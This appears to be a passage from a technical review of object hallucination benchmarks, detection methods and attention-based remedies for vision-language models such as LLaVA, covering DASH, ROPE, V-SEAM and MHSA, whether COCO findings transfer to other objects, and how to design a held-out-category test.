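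Many of the images also produce false yes answers from other models, though at very different rates. On average, Llama 3.2-VL answered yes to 11% of the images found for other models. The rate was 19% for the smaller version of Qwen2-VL and 18% for one with ten times as many parameters. It was highest, at 60%, for a version of the Prismatic model that uses CLIP as its image encoder. With SigLIP instead, the rate fell to 43%, but that version also recognised fewer objects that were present (77% against 83%), so part of the improvement may come from answering yes less readily.

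DASH-B, a smaller benchmark from Augustin and colleagues, has 1,341 images for seventy objects. Each image had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. GPT-4o-mini wrongly said the object was present in 23% of the images, and PaliGemma2-3B did so in 59%, compared with 2.7% of the absent objects in POPE. Because the images were chosen for having misled other models, these rates don't show how often a model would be wrong about an ordinary photograph.

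### Rarer names, more misleading images

The 100 Open Images categories in DASH make it possible to compare common and rare objects. Augustin and colleagues sorted the dataset's categories from most to least frequent and took 25 each from the top, about a tenth of the way down, the middle and the bottom. Some of the bottom 25 do not occur in the dataset.

For all three models, the search found more misleading images per object when the object was rarer. Generating images helped most with common objects, for which searching with written descriptions found relatively few misleading images. Augustin and colleagues conclude that an object's frequency strongly indicates how vulnerable a model is to hallucinating it.

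This is the most direct evidence that models wrongly say yes more often to rare names, but the number of images found is not a false positive rate. The search may have had more chances to succeed with rare objects. Suppose it retrieves 1,000 images of scenes that suggest a chair, and the detector removes the 600 that show one, leaving 400. Of 1,000 images that suggest a ptarmigan, a bird of cold regions, perhaps ten show one, leaving 990. A model that says yes to 10% of the remaining images would produce 40 misleading images for chairs and 99 for ptarmigans. The next step looks for images similar to these, which could widen the gap. Dividing the number of yes answers by the number of images that passed the detector would remove this problem.

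The detector may also miss rare objects more often, in which case some supposed hallucinations would be correct answers. The manual check limits this error to a small share of the images overall, but Augustin and colleagues do not break it down by frequency. Rare categories also tend to have more specific names, which can be harder to check than a common one such as "chair". The annotators couldn't tell, for example, whether one plate of food was kai yang, a Thai chicken dish.

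Models may also be more vulnerable on rare objects because their training included fewer questions about them. PaliGemma was trained on questions of the form "Is [object] in the image?" about Open Images, and presumably more of these were about common objects. When Augustin and colleagues used that wording to ask about the misleading images, PaliGemma answered yes for only 31%, compared with an average of 72% over eleven wordings. But the two LLaVA-NeXT models were also more vulnerable on rare objects despite having no training on Open Images, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

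Models may hallucinate rare objects because they have learned to associate the objects' names with unrelated images. When asked about ptarmigans, PaliGemma answered yes for photographs of mountains. Augustin and colleagues note that several mountains in the United States are called Ptarmigan Peak, so the word probably appears on the web next to pictures with no bird in them. For Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral answered yes for images of German festivals and fountain pens. Many correct examples would presumably outweigh such associations for a common object, but the model may have learned little else about a rare one.

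A model that reports a ptarmigan in a picture of a mountain has a tendency specific to that rare word. Neither prediction quite describes this, since the model isn't confusing the ptarmigan with another bird or falling back on a common object. Such errors happen with common objects too, and PaliGemma also reported apples in pictures of colourful wellington boots.

### ROPE: naming objects that are really there

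Unlike DASH, which uses questions about absent objects, the ROPE benchmark (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation) from Chen, Ma and colleagues tests whether models misname objects that are present. They draw red boxes around five objects in a photograph and ask the model to choose a name for each from a list of fifty. The photographs come from a version of COCO with additional labels and from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Chen and colleagues count every wrong name as a hallucination, even though the object being named is always in the photograph.

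The table gives the share of correct names, in percent, for images outside the datasets' training sets. Guessing at random would give 2%.

| Model | Question | Five of the same class | Random mix | Five different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | All five at once | 63.1 | 27.6 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | One at a time | 71.9 | 42.7 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o | All five at once | 80.3 | 63.3 | 54.5 |
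| GPT-4o | One at a time | 79.8 | 63.5 | 53.7 |

LLaVA-13B made more mistakes when it had to name all five objects together than when it named one, and far more when the five were all different. GPT-4o did about equally well with one object or five. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Chen and colleagues compared the objects that LLaVA-13B named correctly with those it got wrong. They used the number of times each class appears in COCO as a stand-in for its frequency in training. The results matched both predictions. The model made fewer mistakes about objects from common classes, and when it was wrong, it tended to choose the name of a common class.

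The share of the image taken up by all objects of the marked object's class mattered, but the size of the marked object itself had no statistically significant effect. A small jar among many other jars was easier for LLaVA-13B to name than a jar on its own. This may account for some of the frequency effect, because common objects such as people and chairs often appear in groups. Chen and colleagues look at each factor separately, so their comparison cannot show how much frequency matters once the number of similar objects is held constant.

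Some biases also arise within a single answer and have nothing to do with how common the object was in training. In one test, the first four objects belonged to one class and the fifth to another. When LLaVA was given the correct names for the first four, it nearly always repeated that name for the fifth. Its accuracy on the fifth object was almost zero, compared with 23% when it was asked about that object alone. LLaVA also favoured names near the start of the list of fifty.

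### Errors sorted by training frequency

LLaVA-1.5's training data is public, so researchers can check whether its errors involve objects that are rare in that data. In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list the objects mentioned in the training conversations and an object detector to confirm which ones were in the images. They then ranked the objects by frequency and looked up the ranks of those involved in LLaVA-1.5's answers on POPE and MME (a broader benchmark of perception and reasoning).

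Objects in wrong answers ranked slightly lower on average than those in correct answers, at 336 versus 319 on POPE and 1,035 versus 842 on MME. The smaller difference on POPE makes sense because its questions cover only eighty common categories. But Song and colleagues do not separate a wrong yes from a wrong no, so rare objects may simply be harder for the model to find. MME's questions also cover much more than whether an object is present.

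The figures from Song and colleagues don't really support their further claim that rare objects account for most of the errors. Half of the errors involve the least common objects, which make up over 99.7% of all object types, and the other half involve the most common ones, which make up less than 0.3%. The rarer objects also appear in 51% to 60% of the training examples, so they don't seem to cause many more errors than their share of the training data would suggest.

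Changing the training data tests more directly whether rarity causes hallucination. Song and colleagues removed some examples of common objects and added generated examples of rare ones, keeping the total the same. LLaVA-1.5 improved on most of their benchmarks, but its POPE score stayed at 86.9. The unchanged score is weak evidence against an effect of frequency, since POPE has no questions about rare objects.

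An object can also be common by itself but rare in combination with another. For *ODE*, Tu, Hu and Sang (2024) generated images of pairs of objects that often, seldom or never appear together, and of objects paired at random. They asked five models to describe the images and to answer yes-or-no questions about other objects. Four of the models hallucinated more, as measured by CHAIR, when describing random pairs than when describing the most frequent pairs. LLaVA-1.5's score was 45.2% for random pairs and 38.9% for the most frequent ones. But on questions about absent objects, three of the five models did better with random pairs. LLaVA-1.5's false positive rate was 30% with random pairs and 45% with frequent pairs.

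One explanation is that a familiar scene helps a model describe what is there but also leads it to mention objects that aren't. However, the CHAIR scores should be treated with some caution, because LLaVA-1.5 scored only 7.7% on the photographs of an older benchmark, and the generated images, like those in OpenCHAIR, may show unlabelled background objects. The comparison also tests unusual combinations, so it provides little evidence about objects that are rare in themselves.

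### What a test on LVIS would need

LVIS sorts categories into bands by the number of training images in which annotators labelled them. Rare categories have 1 to 10 images, common ones 11 to 100, and frequent ones more than 100. A tester could ask the same question about every category, using only images in which annotators confirmed that the object was absent. With about 50 such images per category in the validation set, 300 rare categories would provide 15,000 questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, they would produce 150 wrong "yes" answers, enough for a useful comparison between bands, though the rate for any single category would be very uncertain.

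DASH's results indicate that models hallucinate rare objects in particular scenes, such as ptarmigans in mountain scenes, and LVIS's mostly random images could miss nearly all of these scenes. Testers could check for this with a second set of images that resemble the object or its usual surroundings, after people confirm that the object is absent. They would have to choose the images in the same way for every frequency band and report the share in which the model wrongly says the object is present.

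The bands are also only a rough guide to how often an object appears in a model's training data. They are based on image counts in LVIS, whose photographs show mostly everyday scenes. Army tanks, for instance, hardly ever appear in such scenes, but the web has plenty of pictures of them. For models with public training data, a tester could count how often each object's name occurs in that data and check whether the count predicts errors better than the LVIS band does.

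The test also needs questions about objects that are present, because a model that answers no to every unfamiliar word would have a false positive rate of zero on rare objects without recognising any of them. LVIS has very few images of each rare category, so a tester would have to pool the results across all the rare categories or collect more images.

Measuring hallucination in captions would require a separate study, because LVIS leaves most categories unchecked in any one image. People would have to check each mentioned object against the image and record whether each error invented an object or misnamed something in the picture. Models seldom mention rare objects, so even a rough error rate for them would require a very large number of captions.

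## Do explanations and remedies found on COCO hold for other objects?

In the few published tests, remedies fitted on one dataset also raise scores on another, but mostly because the models find more of the objects that are present. Where the false positive rate can be calculated, it usually goes up. Methods that detect hallucinated objects from a model's internal signals still work on Objects365, though less well than on COCO. Because these tests mix COCO's categories with others, they don't show whether an explanation found on COCO objects, such as benches and cups, also applies to objects outside COCO, such as hats and candles.

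### Three ways to look inside a model

Many of these studies examine LLaVA-1.5-7B, which divides a photograph into 576 patches. It represents each patch and each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from other patches and words. A head's attention weights show how much it takes from each patch or word.

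A common explanation is that models hallucinate when their attention heads take too much from the text and too little from the image. A detection method called SVAR adds up the attention from an object's word to the image patches and treats a low total as a sign of hallucination. Another method, PAS, adds up the attention to the caption written so far and treats a high total as a sign of hallucination. Both come from work on COCO images.

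A second approach looks for a direction in activation space, the space in which the vectors lie. The researcher averages the vectors for hallucinated objects, averages those for real ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the result, scaled to length 1, is d, then a vector h with a large value of h · d resembles the hallucinated group. To remove this component, one calculates:

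h′ = h − (h · d) × d

For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). If this change makes hallucinations rarer, the direction probably helps cause them. *Nullu*, which was tested on COCO, is a method of this general kind.

The third approach reads object words out of the image patches. A model normally turns only its last layer's vectors into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a patch's vector in an earlier layer, so a patch that shows a bench may give a high probability to "bench". The Internal Confidence method takes the highest probability for the object's name across all patches and layers, and treats a low value as a sign of hallucination.

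Park and Li found that this maximum can be high even for hallucinated objects. Their method, GLSim, uses the logit lens only to pick the most relevant patches (32 for LLaVA). It then measures how similar the word's vector is to those patches and to the end of the prompt, which roughly summarises the scene. Each comparison can catch mistakes the other misses. For example, a dining table fitted a birthday party but matched no patch well, while a handbag matched a motorcycle's leather seat but didn't fit the scene. Park and Li compared different settings for GLSim on COCO.

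### Detection works less well on Objects365

Chen and colleagues captioned COCO and Objects365 images with six models and compared seven methods for detecting hallucinations on both datasets. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Signal | COCO | Objects365 |
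|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the word was | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model was about the word | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| Internal Confidence | Logit lens | 76.2 | 66.9 |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity of the word to image patches | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| GLSim | Similarity to patches and to the prompt | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3 | 70.1 |
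| PAS | Attention to the earlier caption | 81.2 | 68.6 |
| Word position | How late the word appears | 79.7 | 66.0 |

None of these methods trains on particular object names, yet each loses between a quarter and half of its advantage over random guessing. Park and Li report a similar drop for GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 83.7% to 72.6%.

Labelling errors can't explain all of the drop on Objects365. If some of the supposed hallucinations are correct mentions that resemble other correct mentions, every method should lose the same share of its lead over chance. But for Qwen3-VL, word position loses most of its lead, while Internal Confidence stays about 19 points above chance.

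This casts doubt on the earlier estimate, based on position alone, that only about 28% of Qwen3-VL's supposed hallucinations on Objects365 are real. SVAR has an AUROC of 71.5% for this model, and under the same assumption even a perfect signal couldn't reach that unless at least 43% were real. The model's true hallucination rate would then be at least 19%. That minimum is still below the estimate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the evidence that labels caused the reversed ranking is weaker than it seemed from position alone.

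On COCO, a word's position in the caption predicts hallucinations surprisingly well, even though it reflects neither the photograph nor the caption's meaning. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, based on 500 COCO images and three older models. They argue that a model that has described what it recognises still tries to complete the description and starts adding likely objects, so length itself is not the cause. Hallucinations came earlier when they either cropped the photographs to the central third or put two sentences of description into the prompt.

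Chen and colleagues tested whether the detection methods simply track a word's position in the caption. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. In one version they deleted all the sentences before the object's own, and in the other they replaced those sentences with filler unrelated to the image. Both versions remove information, but only deletion moves the word closer to the start of the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS's warning scores, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens.

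For the same model, SVAR and PAS worked almost as well when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, but dropped to near chance when the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first. Chen and colleagues found a similar reliance on position on Objects365. A method that can't tell whether an object is in the picture can therefore still transfer from COCO's 80 categories to Objects365's 365, because captions on both datasets mention objects in a similar order.

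### V-SEAM: from GQA to POPE

To find out whether a head causes errors, one has to change it and see what happens. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, did this for LLaVA and InstructBLIP with 12,647 GQA questions. The object questions were about animals, vehicles and indoor objects, and the others about colours, materials, actions and spatial relations. The procedure is as follows:

1. Replace one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and record how the probability of the correct answer changes.
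2. Find the helpful heads. These are the ones whose replacement lowers that probability most on questions that the model had answered correctly.
3. Find the harmful heads, whose replacement raises it most on questions that the model had got wrong.
4. Multiply the output of each helpful head by a factor between 1 and 2, and that of each harmful head by a factor between 0 and 1. The heads with the largest effects get the strongest adjustment.

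On GQA, this raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%. Removing ten harmful heads alone gave 88.5%, while removing ten random heads gave 84.6%, so the choice of heads mattered. Wang and colleagues chose the heads using the test questions, but this was not the main reason for the gain. When they used only a tenth of the questions to choose heads, LLaVA still improved by almost three points on the full set.

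They then applied the heads and factors from GQA to LLaVA's answers on POPE. The false positive rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall:

| POPE negatives | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.7 → 88.5 | 76.7 → 80.0 | 3.3 → 3.0 |
| Popular | 85.8 → 86.6 | 76.7 → 79.8 | 5.1 → 6.6 |
| Adversarial | 83.5 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 79.5 | 9.7 → 10.9 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points, slightly more than when Wang and colleagues chose the heads on a fifth of POPE's own questions, so the adjustment does transfer. But LLaVA improved mostly by finding more of the objects present. It hallucinated slightly more on the popular and adversarial sets and slightly less on the random one. The published F1 scores imply somewhat different false positive rates, but they change in the same directions.

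The test is also weak evidence about new objects. It transfers from GQA to POPE, which has fewer categories, and Wang and colleagues had picked GQA questions about frequent concepts. Both benchmarks use photographs from COCO's collection. The POPE comparison also has no control with randomly chosen heads, so other adjustments of the same size might also make LLaVA answer yes more often.

### MHSA: from COCO to Objects365

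*MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test, because it trains a remedy on COCO and evaluates it on Objects365. The remedy corrects a model's attention to the image just before the model answers a POPE-style question. A small neural network, the detector, takes as input the attention weights from the answer to every image patch, in every layer and head, which amount to 589,824 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the detector predicts that the answer will be wrong, a second network calculates a correction to the weights, and the model answers again with the corrected attention.

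The second network is trained to keep the correction small while getting the detector to accept the corrected weights and the vision-language model to give the right answer. The vision-language model itself doesn't change.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Ding and colleagues report the following results with separate training for each dataset. The false positive rate is calculated from precision and recall, on the assumption that half of the questions are about absent objects:

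| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of yes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.5 → 90.7 | 78.6 → 93.9 | 84.5 → 92.3 | 43.1 → 52.0 | 7 → 10 |
| Objects365 | 90.6 → 85.7 | 72.8 → 98.1 | 80.7 → 91.5 | 40.2 → 57.0 | 8 → 16 |
| Open Images | 72.7 → 74.2 | 90.1 → 96.1 | 80.5 → 83.7 | 60.9 → 63.3 | 34 → 33 |

On Objects365, F1 rises by almost eleven points, the largest gain in the main results, but the rate of object hallucination doubles. Judged by F1 alone, this would look like the method's greatest success against hallucination. With the other two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, the false positive rate also rises on every dataset in the main results.

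The training data probably explain this. Ding and colleagues seem to count both wrong yeses and wrong noes as hallucinations. LLaVA's training set for Objects365 has about 125,000 examples, of which 47,300 are one type of error and 15,400 the other. Before correction, LLaVA answers yes to only 40% of the questions, so the larger group is almost certainly the wrong noes. The correction therefore learns mainly to stop the model from missing objects.

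Besides making LLaVA say yes more readily, MHSA also seems to help it distinguish present objects from absent ones. With MHSA, LLaVA reaches 90.4% accuracy on Objects365, whereas just lowering its threshold for a yes could get it to about 85%. That estimate assumes a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, in which the evidence for present and absent objects follows two bell curves of equal width.

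The results for Open Images are harder to interpret. Before any correction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's false positive rate there is about 2% for random negatives and about 51% for adversarial ones. This gap would make sense if many of the objects used as adversarial negatives were actually in the photographs. Ding and colleagues say they followed POPE's procedure. If that meant treating every unlabelled class as absent, some of the training answers were wrong too.

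For the transfer test, they trained the correction on one dataset and applied it to another. These are the F1 scores on Objects365:

| Model | No correction | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.7 | 89.5 | 91.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 82.8 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |

Training on COCO gives 82% of the full gain on Objects365 for LLaVA and 98% for the other two models. Training on Objects365 works better on COCO than training on COCO itself. Ding and colleagues conclude that MHSA corrects attention in a general way. These results make it unlikely that the correction works only for COCO's photographs, but the scores don't separate the COCO categories in Objects365 from the other 285. Since all three models said yes too rarely on both datasets, training that simply made them say yes more often would also transfer.

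The results are weaker evidence that unusual attention causes the errors. When Ding and colleagues left out the goal of giving the right answer, leaving only the detector and the limit on size to guide the correction, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 on COCO fell from 85.6% to 84.2%. Producing attention that the detector classed as normal didn't improve the answers without training on correct ones.

MHSA also has a version for captions. It checks only words on CHAIR's list, so it can't directly stop the model from hallucinating other objects, such as hats. With Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered CHAIR_i on COCO from 5.7% to 5.2%.

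### What a COCO-only result can hide

A detector can do well on COCO without learning anything about the photographs. Suppose a model mentions cups and giraffes 100 times each, and 40 of the cups and 2 of the giraffes are hallucinated. A detector that gives every cup a high warning score and every giraffe a low one has an AUROC of 79%, close to the best methods in the earlier comparison, but it can only guess about objects it has never seen.

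This is a risk for any probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal signals. *HaloProbe*, for instance, uses 5,000 COCO images with CHAIR labels, half for training and half for testing. Both halves cover the same eighty categories. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on COCO that combined their seven methods with word position. It reached an AUROC of 89% on other COCO images for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Part of that score could depend on how objects and captions are distributed in COCO.

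The model's familiarity with an object may also matter. In a model trained on COCO, the vectors for a chair may differ clearly between pictures with and without one, while those for a candlestick may not. A direction that separates real chairs from hallucinated ones could then be useless for candlesticks, even if the probe has learned no object names.

Models split uncommon words into several pieces, called tokens, and Chen and colleagues score such a name by its first token. If a model splits "ptarmigan" into "pt", "arm" and "igan", the logit lens picks out patches that suggest "pt", which could begin many other words. This ambiguity should be less of a problem on COCO than on LVIS, because COCO's names are mostly common words.

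Explanations and remedies found on COCO may still hold for other objects. If a head copies likely words from the caption instead of using the image, it may do so for any noun, and COCO's eighty categories, which are quite varied, should be enough to find it. Results from Wang and colleagues offer some support. In LLaVA, the same three heads, in layers 29, 30 and 31, were harmful for questions about objects, attributes and relations, whereas the helpful heads differed between the three types. Suppressing harmful heads may therefore generalise better than strengthening helpful ones. But heads that are harmful across types of question may not be harmful for both common and rare objects.

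### A test with held-out categories

LVIS could settle much of this with its confirmed absences in COCO's photographs. The test would use existence probes. Every answer then comes at the same point, so word position can't serve as a shortcut. It could work as follows:

1. Divide the eighty COCO categories into four groups of twenty. Keep similar ones, such as cups and bowls, in the same group.
2. Fit the probe, direction or set of heads on three of the groups, using LVIS's labelled objects and confirmed absences in the training images.
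3. Freeze it and test it on the validation images, with separate results for the fitted categories, the held-out COCO categories and the LVIS categories that have no counterpart in COCO.
4. Repeat this until each group has been held out once.

A probe should be judged separately on yes answers and no answers, because otherwise it could score well just by recognising which answer the model gave. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), which detects hallucinations from how each head divides its attention among four sources of context, includes this check. On POPE, its probe scores between 0.924 and 0.976 across six models on yes answers alone, while a probe given only the answer scores 0.5. Running the same check on categories held out of training would show whether these high scores depend on the training objects.

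These invented AUROC scores show how to read the results:

| Fitted COCO categories | Held-out COCO categories | Other LVIS categories | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 84 | 82 | A general signal that an object is absent |
| 85 | 83 | 62 | A signal that works only for familiar objects |
| 85 | 60 | 58 | A probe that has learned particular objects |

If the third column is low, the tester should compare names of one token with longer ones before blaming unfamiliarity.

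A test of a remedy should mainly report the change in the false positive rate, along with recall. With about 50 confirmed absences per category, the validation images provide about 4,000 questions about absent COCO objects and more than 50,000 about other absent objects. If a remedy lowers the false positive rate from 2% to 1.5%, the model gives 20 fewer wrong answers for COCO objects, which could be chance, and at least 250 fewer for the others. The test should also include some objects that would be plausible in the image but that people have confirmed are absent.

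The remedy also needs to beat random changes of the same kind. For a set of ten heads, the tester could draw several hundred random sets from the same layers and give them the same scaling factors. For a direction, the random ones should account for about as much of the variation in the model's vectors as the original does. A completely random direction usually accounts for very little, so removing it would change almost nothing and make the comparison too easy. Some random changes will lower the false positive rate by making the model say no more often, so a fair test should compare changes that leave recall about the same.
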